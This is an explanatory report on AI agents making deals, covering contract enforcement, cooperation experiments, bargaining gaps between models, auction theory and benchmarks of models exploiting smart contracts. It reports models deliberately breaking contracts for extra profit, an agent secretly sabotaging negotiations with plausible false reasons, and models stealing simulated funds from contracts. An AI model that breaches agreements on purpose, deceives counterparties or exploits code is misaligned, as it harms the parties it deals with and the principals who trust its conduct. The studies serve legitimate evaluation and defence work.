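| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

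A contract changes what each choice is worth. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Defecting then earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does. The game's software detects every defection and transfers the points, so neither player has to trust the other. But in the sale of a dataset, an evaluator would first have to establish that the file was bad.

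Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players could sustain full cooperation under all four arrangements, so the differences in the table come from how the models played. Reputation did worst. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. When they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the result fell from 32% to 23%. Accurate ratings would therefore not be enough to fix the agent markets described at the start, because agents also have to respond sensibly to them.

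When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without any such arrangement. Selfish agents can therefore learn to cooperate if the rules reward it.

Enforced contracts did not benefit every model equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%, more than full cooperation would have given it, which was possible because contracts move points between players. GPT-4o, the weakest model, averaged 45%, still far better than its −13% without any arrangement. The next section looks at whether trading rules can stop stronger models from getting better prices.

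### Breaking a contract for extra profit

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested newer models on longer, unenforced agreements. In their scenario, a customer orders meals from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivers in even-numbered ones, so there are six payments and five deliveries. They prompted each model to get the best result for itself.

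To test keeping a contract separately from writing one, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts. The counterparty was a program that kept its side for as long as the model did. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, and how many of those breaches were deliberate.

| Model | Broke it as customer | Deliberate | Broke it as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
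| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

The figures for deliberate breaches are less certain than the others because they rely on another model's reading of each agent's reasoning. Over a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning. Most of the other breaches were planning failures, such as a caterer running out of ingredients.

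GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the meals, which is the last-step problem described earlier. On average, it ended up about $22 better off than a program that was in the same position and kept the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering meals after working out that the remaining payments would no longer cover its ingredients.

The models broke contracts at similar rates whether a careful caterer had a 55% or a 95% chance of fulfilling everything, so the difficulty of the terms does not explain the breaches.

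The models were better at protecting themselves. When the counterparty never performed, they stopped performing too in at least 89% of games, though some were slow to stop. As a caterer facing a customer that never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost almost $20 on average before it gave up.

Escrow would prevent the most common breach by customers. It would protect customers less well against breaches by caterers, because a refund doesn't replace a missing meal. The caterer would therefore also need to put up a deposit large enough to cover the customer's loss.

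### Telling agents to keep their word

An easier remedy is to change the agents' instructions. Sajja and Zimmermann added a sentence telling the model to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. In another test, they told the model that it was in a repeated game and that a breach might cost it future contracts with the same counterparty. Either message greatly reduced breaches, to rates between 2.8% and 13.1%. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes, without mention of keeping the contract, had no significant effect.

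The second message worked even though no further contracts followed, so the test measured the effect of telling agents about future business. A dishonest counterparty could tell them the same thing. In CoopEval, the players did meet again, but the models fell well short of full cooperation.

Honesty also reduced earnings. With both messages in the prompt, customers' earnings fell towards those of the program that always complied, and caterers earned much less than that program. A principal that cares only about the current deal therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out. The other party normally can't see the prompt, so a buyer can't assume the seller's agent has been told to behave.

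### Contracts in code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing down an agreement. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the neutral start and finish. Reaching the finish earns 20 points, and each unused chip earns 5. Each of six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against a copy of itself.

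Players can promise to pay for each other's steps later. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average, though the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of two forms:

- In a code contract, the players approve a list of squares that states who pays for each one. The software transfers the chip when a player reaches a listed square, and a player that can't supply a chip it owes scores zero.
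- In a plain-language contract, the record of the negotiation is the agreement. Before each move, an AI judge reads it and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the software transfers the chip.

Code and plain-language contracts are both enforced automatically, so a difference in results between them mostly reflects how the players wrote and understood their agreements. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with a code contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a plain-language contract.

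Plain-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, although the players needed four. They had to arrange the rest during play, and players with plain-language contracts made half as many extra deals, 0.7 per game compared with 1.4. When they turned down an extra deal, they cited their existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code contracts. They seem to have assumed that the contract had settled everything. The short list of squares in a code contract may make it easier to notice what is missing.

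Wyse and colleagues warn that code's precise terms may work less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome. Their game could not reveal this drawback because nothing unexpected happens on the board.

On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Code contracts raised the dependent player's average score by 68% and didn't significantly change the independent player's. In 49% of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, even though only one of them needed help. The independent player could have demanded more but usually didn't find a way to.

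The independent player did better when the contract dealt in points instead of squares, gaining 7.4 points on average when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A one-sided bargain is easy to work out in points, but a good deal in squares also requires planning a new route. Both players were copies of the same model, so the independent player had a stronger position but no greater ability. A more capable agent might well find the routes that these models missed, so the dependent player's gains are weak evidence that it would be protected against such an agent.

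### Planning for things to go wrong

Drafting was harder in the catering tests because the future was uncertain. In the most difficult version, mozzarella cost either $1 or $3, between half and all of an order arrived, and up to two units of each ingredient spoiled every week. Only the caterer knew these odds. It also started with just $20, so one bad week could leave it unable to buy ingredients for the next.

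Sajja and Zimmermann had their three models negotiate contracts under six sets of conditions, in all nine pairings of customer and caterer. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. With little or no uncertainty, every pairing's contracts benefited both sides on average. Under the most difficult conditions, this was true of only three pairings. When uncertainty was just as high but the caterer had more money and the customer valued the meals more, it was true of seven.

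Across all conditions, models accepted deals that made them worse off about 15% of the time. Depending on the model, caterers also ended up with a worse deal than one they had already been offered in 14% to 32% of negotiations. A simple program that opened with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached tended to reach better contracts than the models did, and its lead grew as uncertainty increased.

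The models rarely included clauses for handling shortages, such as letting the caterer make up missing meals the following week, replace one dish with another, or accept a smaller payment. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models to consider such clauses, the models added more of them, but the contracts became hardly any more complete or likely to succeed.

In *CoopEval*, where the games had no such surprises, the models wrote better contracts. In the three-player game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting for every player, whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The players also voted on which proposal to use, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

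Stronger enforcement increases the losses from a badly drafted contract. If nothing enforces the contract, a caterer that has promised too much can limit its losses by walking away. With a deposit at stake, it has to keep buying ingredients at a loss or give up the deposit. An agent that is poor at judging risk may therefore need a cap on its losses more than a stricter contract.

### Spotting a saboteur

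Agents that deal with the same parties repeatedly could use past dealings to decide whom to believe. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested this with groups of five agents that negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five open issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to make every negotiation fail, but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. After each negotiation, the agents rated one another and carried only these ratings into the next.

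The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two tough but honest bargainers, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in at least 82.5% of cases by the fifth negotiation. But the ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of deals with either model. The next table shows results for a setting with one tough bargainer, with ranges across three rating methods.

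| What the agents had | Deals with Grok 4.1 Fast | Deals with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Ratings alone | 35.5–45% | 43–48.5% |
| Ratings and advice on using them | 58–68.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Random ratings and the same advice | 55.5% | 33.5% |

Every project had a deal that all four honest agents could accept, and they could have passed it without the saboteur. They often failed because one honest agent held out for better terms while the saboteur voted no, and two rejections were enough to defeat a proposal. Some agents also assumed a deal was already lost because they expected the saboteur to reject it.

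Sarker and colleagues tested whether the advice helped only by improving the agents' ratings. They gave Grok agents the ratings that other Grok agents had formed without advice, and told them how to use those ratings. In the setting shown in the table, this alone raised the share of deals by an average of 25 percentage points. Gemini formed more accurate ratings than Grok but gained much less from the advice, and its gain was not significant when both bargainers were tough.

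Principals should therefore not assume that an agent will act on a warning just because it has correctly identified a bad counterparty. Detection also depended on the saboteur's ability. Honest agents identified a saboteur running on Gemini in 97% to 99% of assessments, but one running on Grok in only 89% to 96%. All the agents kept the same identity for 20 negotiations, but a saboteur on a public blockchain would not need to.

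### Agents that write their own smart contracts

The next step is for agents to write the program that enforces their agreement. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a project on this by Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa. Marro reports in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that agents that didn't trust each other negotiated useful contracts and enforced them by writing them as smart contracts.

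Marro says the resulting enforcement systems "cannot be undermined". This is too strong, because when agents write the program themselves, a drafting mistake becomes a mistake in the enforcement. Marro gives no failure rates, so the project is evidence that agents can write such programs, but not that they do so reliably.

The project helped to shape ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme with nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes the aim as letting agents make contracts with one another without intermediaries. The programme funds open-source tools and basic research, and ARIA is still accepting proposals for both. The tools include software that turns a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, and guardrails that stop an agent from being talked out of that policy during a negotiation.

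The programme will test agents in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where they will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the site with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It first planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, with a prize pool of several million pounds.

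The experiments above included agents that broke promises or blocked deals, but none that searched for flaws in a contract's code or planted instructions in a message. Red teams would add such attacks. Under the rules ARIA outlined in February 2026, a red team's only goal is to make another agent violate its security policy, for example by leaking data. Ordinary competitors are scored on both security and completed tasks, so an agent can't win by refusing every trade.

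## Can trading rules stop a stronger agent from getting better terms?

An escrow enforces a lopsided bargain as reliably as a fair one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how lopsided bargains can get when nobody cheats. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up a week-long classified market for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent with $100 to spend then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for each employee without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

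Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew which model they had. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences for a market with a median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

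The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help significantly. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

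This was a small trial among volunteers, with two models from one company. But it suggests that a principal can't count on noticing a bad bargain or on fixing the problem with tougher instructions.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gains from trade when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer.

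This ranking did not hold across companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the better models at finding deals with large joint gains, but as a seller it kept only 27% of those gains against the leading models from OpenAI and Google. A principal therefore can't use an agent's general ability alone to judge how well it bargains.

The experimenters' instructions about patience affected how the gains were split more than the choice of model did. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the gains when their instructions made them more patient than the seller, and about 26% when the seller was more patient. A principal can change such an instruction for free. However, both agents knew how patient the other was, and a real counterparty might not believe a claim of patience.

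*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, studied more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. More capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results. Gaps in ability affected treaty negotiations less than the other two games, in which agents divided items or funded shared projects. But an earlier thesis with the same title (2026) found strong signs of exploitation in its diplomatic game too, so it is unclear which kinds of bargaining best protect a weaker agent.

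Differences between newer models are still large. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers. A model scored 1 for getting the price down to the supplier's cost and 0.5 for accepting the opening quote. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596. With an $800 bargaining range, as in the running example's dataset purchase, that difference is worth about $172 per purchase.

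Some results suggest that a more capable agent does not automatically get better terms. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), two models with about 70 billion parameters each ended up roughly 1,260 profit units apart in the same role. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could accurately describe what the other side wanted but did not reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. Opening offers largely determined the final terms. In a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations described by MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones.

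A fast agent can also win business without offering better terms. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors. These agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Responding first was worth 10 to 30 times more than responding later. Customers' total gains also fell when their agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

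A trading rule could remove this advantage by setting a deadline for proposals and having ordinary software rank those that meet the customer's requirements by price. A reply after one second would then count the same as a reply after one minute. It is harder to find a rule that removes a stronger agent's advantage in bargaining.

### Prices that bargaining cannot change

A trading rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misstating how much it values what is being traded, whatever the other participants do. An agent trading under such a rule therefore doesn't need to predict what a cleverer counterparty will do.

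The simplest example is a posted price. Suppose a program offers the dataset at $1,000, and each side can only say yes or no. The buyer values the data at $1,400 and the seller's cost is $600, so both should say yes. Neither can improve the price by bluffing, flattering the other side or waiting.

A second-price auction also works when several buyers want the same thing. Each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three buyers value exclusive rights to the dataset at $1,400, $1,200 and $900. If they all bid honestly, the first one wins and pays $1,200. That buyer can't do better with a different bid:

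- A bid of $1,300 still wins and still costs $1,200.
- A bid of $1,100 loses the auction, along with a gain of $200.
- A bid of $1,600 changes the result only if a rival bids between $1,400 and $1,600, and the buyer then pays more than the data is worth to it.

The economist William Vickrey explained this in 1961. A bid determines whether the bidder wins, but the other bids determine what it pays.

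Strategy-proofness protects an agent only if the agent knows what the goods are worth to its principal. A buyer's agent fooled by a misleading sample will honestly accept a terrible deal. The protection also covers only one trade at a time. If the seller learns from the first auction that a buyer will pay $1,400, it can set a minimum price of $1,399 in the next one. A buyer that expects to return may want to hide how much it would pay, unless the program running the auction keeps the bids secret.

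### What a fixed price costs

A posted price blocks some trades that would benefit both sides. If the dataset cost $1,100 to supply, the seller would refuse a posted price of $1,000, even though the buyer would pay $1,200.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2,000. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and the average gain is then a third of $2,000. Ideal trade therefore yields a sixth of $2,000 on average, or about $333.

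One way to try to stop a stronger agent from getting better terms is a double auction that splits the difference. The buyer and the seller each submit a price to a program. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, every worthwhile trade takes place. But the buyer can lower the price by understating what the item is worth to it, and the seller can raise the price by overstating its cost.

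In the best equilibrium, both sides shade their prices in a predictable way. A buyer with value *v* and a seller with cost *c* give the prices

⅔*v* + 1/12 and ⅔*c* + 1/4.

For the dataset, where *v* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.3, the buyer bids $1,100 and the seller asks $900, so they trade at $1,000. But they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, which is $500. If the dataset cost $1,000 to supply, they would miss a gain of $400. The average gain in this equilibrium is 9/64, or $281.

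With a posted price of $1,000 (1/2), the agents trade only if the buyer's value is above $1,000 and the seller's cost is below it. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average gain when they trade is $1,000 (1/2). Counting the cases where they don't trade, the average gain is $250 (1/8).

The double auction looks better until one side is more capable. Suppose the seller's agent naively reports its true cost, and the buyer's agent knows this. The buyer's agent then does best by bidding two thirds of what the item is worth to it.

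| Rule and behaviour | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, both honest | $167 | $167 | $333 |
| Split the difference, best equilibrium | $141 | $141 | $281 |
| Split the difference, naive seller and shrewd buyer | $222 | $74 | $296 |
| Posted price of $1,000 | $125 | $125 | $250 |

The posted price gives up a quarter of the possible gains, but it raises the naive seller's average from $74 to $125. Two equally skilled agents would do better with the double auction if each correctly predicts how much the other will shade its price. The double auction also has many other equilibria, some much worse.

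### Why no rule avoids the trade-off

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no better rule can get rid of these losses entirely. Their theorem applies when each side privately knows its own value or cost, the two are independent, and their ranges overlap, so that neither side can be certain that trade is worthwhile. No rule can then have all of these properties in equilibrium:

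- Trade takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then.
- Both sides expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- The rule needs no money from outside.

An outside subsidy would solve the problem. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both can safely be honest. For the dataset, the buyer would pay $600 and the seller would receive $1,400, so someone else would have to supply $800. Over many such trades, the subsidy would average $333, which is the entire gain from ideal trade.

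Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that without a subsidy, no rule can achieve an average gain from trade above 9/64 in the evenly spread case. The double auction's best equilibrium reaches this limit, but only if both agents play it correctly.

A strategy-proof rule is more restricted still. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that if such a rule balances its budget and never forces anyone into a loss, trade between two parties is essentially at a posted price. This is mainly because the price the buyer pays can't depend on the buyer's own report, or the buyer would change its report to get a better price. For the same reason, the amount the seller receives can't depend on the seller's report. If there is no subsidy and nobody takes a cut, the two amounts are the same, so the price can't depend on either report. Someone has to set it beforehand, though they may pick it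 at random.

These limits also apply to a neutral mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a confidential language model that proposes a replacement for two parties' deal. The replacement takes effect only if both accept it. The mediator can find improvements that neither side would risk suggesting. But if its proposal depends on what the parties tell it, each has a reason to exaggerate, and an agent that exaggerates more skilfully can get better terms.

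### Who sets the price?

If the seller sets the posted price, much of the protection disappears. In the evenly spread case, a seller with cost *c* does best by charging (1 + *c*)/2. For the dataset, that is $1,300, which leaves the buyer with $100 of the $800 gain. The average total gain is still $250, but the seller now gets two thirds of it, or $167, and the buyer gets $83.

A more capable seller can do better than this by estimating what each buyer is willing to pay. If its agent works out from earlier conversations that the buyer's limit is $1,400, it can post a price of $1,399. The buyer still can't gain by misreporting its value, but it gains only one dollar from the trade. A fixed price therefore protects both sides only if neither controls it.

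The two agents could instead use the average price of similar sales between other parties. This works for standard goods, such as an hour of computing time. But a seller could push up the average by selling to itself at high prices, and circular payments are already common on Base. For an unusual dataset, there may be no similar sales.

A market with many buyers and sellers can set prices from their own bids while losing little trade. Preston McAfee published a strategy-proof rule of this kind in 1992. In a simplified version, the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and cancels the least valuable match. Suppose three buyers bid $1,400, $1,300 and $1,100, and three sellers ask $600, $700 and $900. The program cancels the match between the $1,100 buyer and the $900 seller. The other two buyers each pay $1,100, the other two sellers each receive $900, and the operator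 keeps the difference.

No remaining trader's bid affects that trader's own price. The cancelled trade was worth $200 out of a possible $1,600, and this share becomes very small in a large market. But the operator's $400 comes out of the traders' gains, and someone who trades under several identities can still influence the price.

### Rules that a weaker agent can follow

When a rule rewards strategy, people who play honestly tend to bear the losses. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez (2008) examined this in Boston's former system for assigning children to public schools. Each school first admitted the children who had ranked it first, and considered second choices only if it had places left.

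Under Boston's old system for assigning school places, a family with high priority at a good local school could miss out on it by honestly ranking a very popular school first. If the child didn't get into the popular school, the local school might already have given its last place to a lower-priority child whose parents had strategically ranked the local school first. Pathak and Sönmez showed that honest families effectively lose their priority to sophisticated ones under this system, so sophisticated families may want to keep it. In 2005, Boston replaced it with one under which families can safely rank schools in their true order.

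Even a strategy-proof rule helps only if the agent understands that honesty is safe. Shengwu Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that whenever a participant could depart from the honest strategy, the worst possible outcome from staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome from departing.

A sealed second-price auction fails this test. A buyer that honestly bids $1,400 may lose and gain nothing, while one that bids $1,300 may win and pay almost nothing if the other bids are very low. Honest bidding is still best, but a buyer can see this only by comparing the two bids against the same rival bids.

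An ascending auction passes this test. The price rises in steps, and at each step a buyer only has to decide whether to stay in or leave. When the price is $1,100, a buyer that values the item at $1,400 gains nothing by leaving. If it stays in until the price reaches $1,400, it can't lose anything and may gain. A posted price also passes, because the buyer can only accept or decline.

### Do AI agents bid honestly?

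Tests with language models support Li's distinction. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave three bidders random values between $0 and $49. They chose four older models because these still made mistakes. All four bid too low on average in the sealed second-price auction, but came closer to their true values in the ascending auction.

| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, ascending price |
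|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In the sealed auction, the models most often explained that bidding just below their value would keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but not when they pay the second-highest bid, as they did here. A short reminder that the bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about what their opponents would do made the errors larger on average. An agent that is weak at strategy may therefore do better without being asked to think strategically.

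*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in published experiments. Both models and people bid more honestly when the price rises than when they submit sealed bids, though people tend to bid too much where most models bid too little. In a simulated online auction with a fixed end, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period, when rivals had little chance to respond. That share fell to 7% when late bids extended the auction, so an extension rule makes speed less useful.

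Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two older open-weight models in a second-price auction where three bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90. When its value was 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value still won every time, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the smaller model's bidding errors. A bid of 75 was harmless because the next bidder valued the item at only 65, but it would have lost to a rival who bid 85.

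More capable models bid more accurately, but some are sensitive to how the rules are worded. In tests by Zhu, Shah and Parkes, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same under the standard description, but its bids were off by $8.70 on average when a reworded version described the payment as a "price to win" determined by the other bids. It had often worked out the correct strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid.

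The rule had not changed, so a counterparty that writes the description could lower an agent's bid without breaking any rule. A principal can avoid this by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, recognise the auction type and submit the true value.

### Auctioneers who cheat

Bidders in a second-price auction also have to trust whoever runs it. In the auction with bids of $1,400, $1,200 and $900, the auctioneer could tell the winner that the second-highest bid was $1,390. If the bids are secret, the winner can't tell that this is false and pays an extra $190.

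Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li (2020) called an auction credible if the auctioneer has no reason to break the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. They assumed the auctioneer wants as much revenue as possible and communicates with each bidder privately. Under standard assumptions about how bidders' values are distributed, they proved that no revenue-maximising auction can be at once credible, strategy-proof and decided by a single round of sealed bids.

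| Auction | Credible | Strategy-proof | Single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sealed bids, winner pays second-highest bid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascending price with a suitable minimum | Yes | Yes | No |

When winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer can't invent a higher price. But bidders then have to work out how far below their value to bid, which favours better forecasters.

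In the ascending auction, a dishonest auctioneer could pretend that a rival was still bidding after the price passed $1,200. But the real winner might then drop out, and the auctioneer would lose the sale. Akbarpour and Li showed that this risk outweighs the possible gain if the auctioneer has set the right minimum price and knows only the general spread of bidders' values. An ascending auction is easier for a weak bidder to play and harder for the auctioneer to rig, but an auctioneer that could guess the winner's limit from its past behaviour might still profit from cheating.

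Two agents that don't trust an auctioneer can have a contract host run the second-price rule, or have the bidders commit to sealed bids on a blockchain and reveal them later. Either method can stop the auctioneer from changing the bids after seeing them, but neither stops a seller from entering its own auction under a false name. If the seller guesses that someone will bid $1,400, it can bid $1,390, and the program will charge the winner $1,390 under the second-price rule.

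### Reservation prices and spending caps

Most deals don't go through an auction or a market with a neutral price. An agent that has to negotiate can still have a reservation price, the worst price it will accept. For the dataset, the buyer's is $1,400 and the seller's is $600.

Some agents break their limits even when told to follow them. Liang and Xu instructed every model to reject deals that would lose money. The three leading models always did, but the three oldest ones accepted such deals in 19% of their negotiations. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36%. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, probably because they had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs. The software that enforces an agent's limits should therefore also calculate each deal's profit.

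Such a check is easier when offers follow a fixed format, because the software can then read the price without interpreting a conversation. A fixed format can also improve the deals. In a bargaining test by Albayaydh and Zhao, it raised Llama 4 Scout's results from 71% to about 83% of the best possible joint outcome.

A cap at the buyer's true value prevents losses but still lets a persuasive seller take the whole gain. The principal can do better by setting the cap lower. Suppose the buyer values the data at $1,400, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $2,000, and the seller always talks the price up to the cap.

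| Buyer's cap | Chance of a trade | Buyer's gain per trade | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| $1,100 | 55% | $300 | $165 |
| $700 | 35% | $700 | $245 |
| $400 | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |

A cap of $700 is best in this case. It lets the buyer credibly refuse to pay more, as a small budget does in a trade of secrets, but it halves the chance of a trade compared with a cap of $1,400. The less a principal trusts its agent to resist persuasion, the lower it should set the cap, and the more good deals it will miss.

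*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that inflexible opponents are hard to exploit. Its agent played more than 117,000 economic games and did worst in negotiation, mainly against simple programs that rarely accepted counter-offers. The results don't show how well those programs did themselves. If both sides are inflexible, they may not trade at all. A buyer that won't go above $900 and a seller that won't go below $1,100 would miss out on the entire $800 gain from trading the dataset.

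A softer approach is to make unfair demands unprofitable. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes a game in which two agents can read each other's code. Full cooperation gives each agent 12 points. The first agent instead proposes a plan that gives itself 14 and the second 9. If the second refuses, both get 8. The second agent does better to refuse, even though it gets one point less in this game, because an agent known to accept such plans will keep receiving them.

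An agent can deter unfair demands without refusing them every time. Suppose the buyer considers $1,000 a fair price for the dataset, but the seller demands $1,200, which would raise its gain from $400 to $600. If the buyer's agent accepts the higher price only 60% of the time, the seller's expected gain from demanding it is $360, so it does better to ask for $1,000. When the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, the buyer still gets a deal more than half the time. This works only if the buyer's agent roughly knows the seller's cost and the seller believes the agent will follow the policy. A seller that convincingly exaggerates its costs can make $1,200 look fair.

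Limits must also cover the total of related payments. If the buyer's agent has a cap of $1,000 per payment but no overall budget, a seller's agent could split the dataset into five files and persuade it to pay $1,000 for each. A total budget of $1,000 for the dataset would prevent this, but only if the software can tell that the five files belong to the same purchase.

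## Can a more capable agent break the contract or its host?

A counterparty that can't bargain for a better price may still be able to steal the money. Escrows, auctions and spending caps are all programs, so an agent that is good at finding software flaws can look for one in the program or break into the machine that runs it.

### How often models break contract code

Smart contracts make such attacks easy to quantify. Researchers can copy a real contract and its balance into a simulation, let an AI model attack it, and measure how much it steals without harming anyone. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in 2025 with SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Each model got the source code and an hour to steal what it could. Together, ten models broke 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

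The models' training data may describe many of these attacks. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19, or about 56%, of the tested contracts that attackers first exploited after that data ended. The simulated thefts were worth up to $4.6 million, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that.

Xiao and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have profited. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

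In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated test on 12 contracts, using only exploits reported after 1 January 2026. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, broke all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, though this trend could look quite different with another 12 contracts.

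OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built another test, EVMbench, from the results of 40 code audits, most of which were public contests to find flaws. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

Models did worse at defence than at attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that in the first version of the test, no model found more than 45.6% of the flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5%. The exploit score covers a smaller, selected set of flaws, which makes the gap look larger than it is. But OpenAI noticed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, whereas agents told to steal kept trying until the money was gone.

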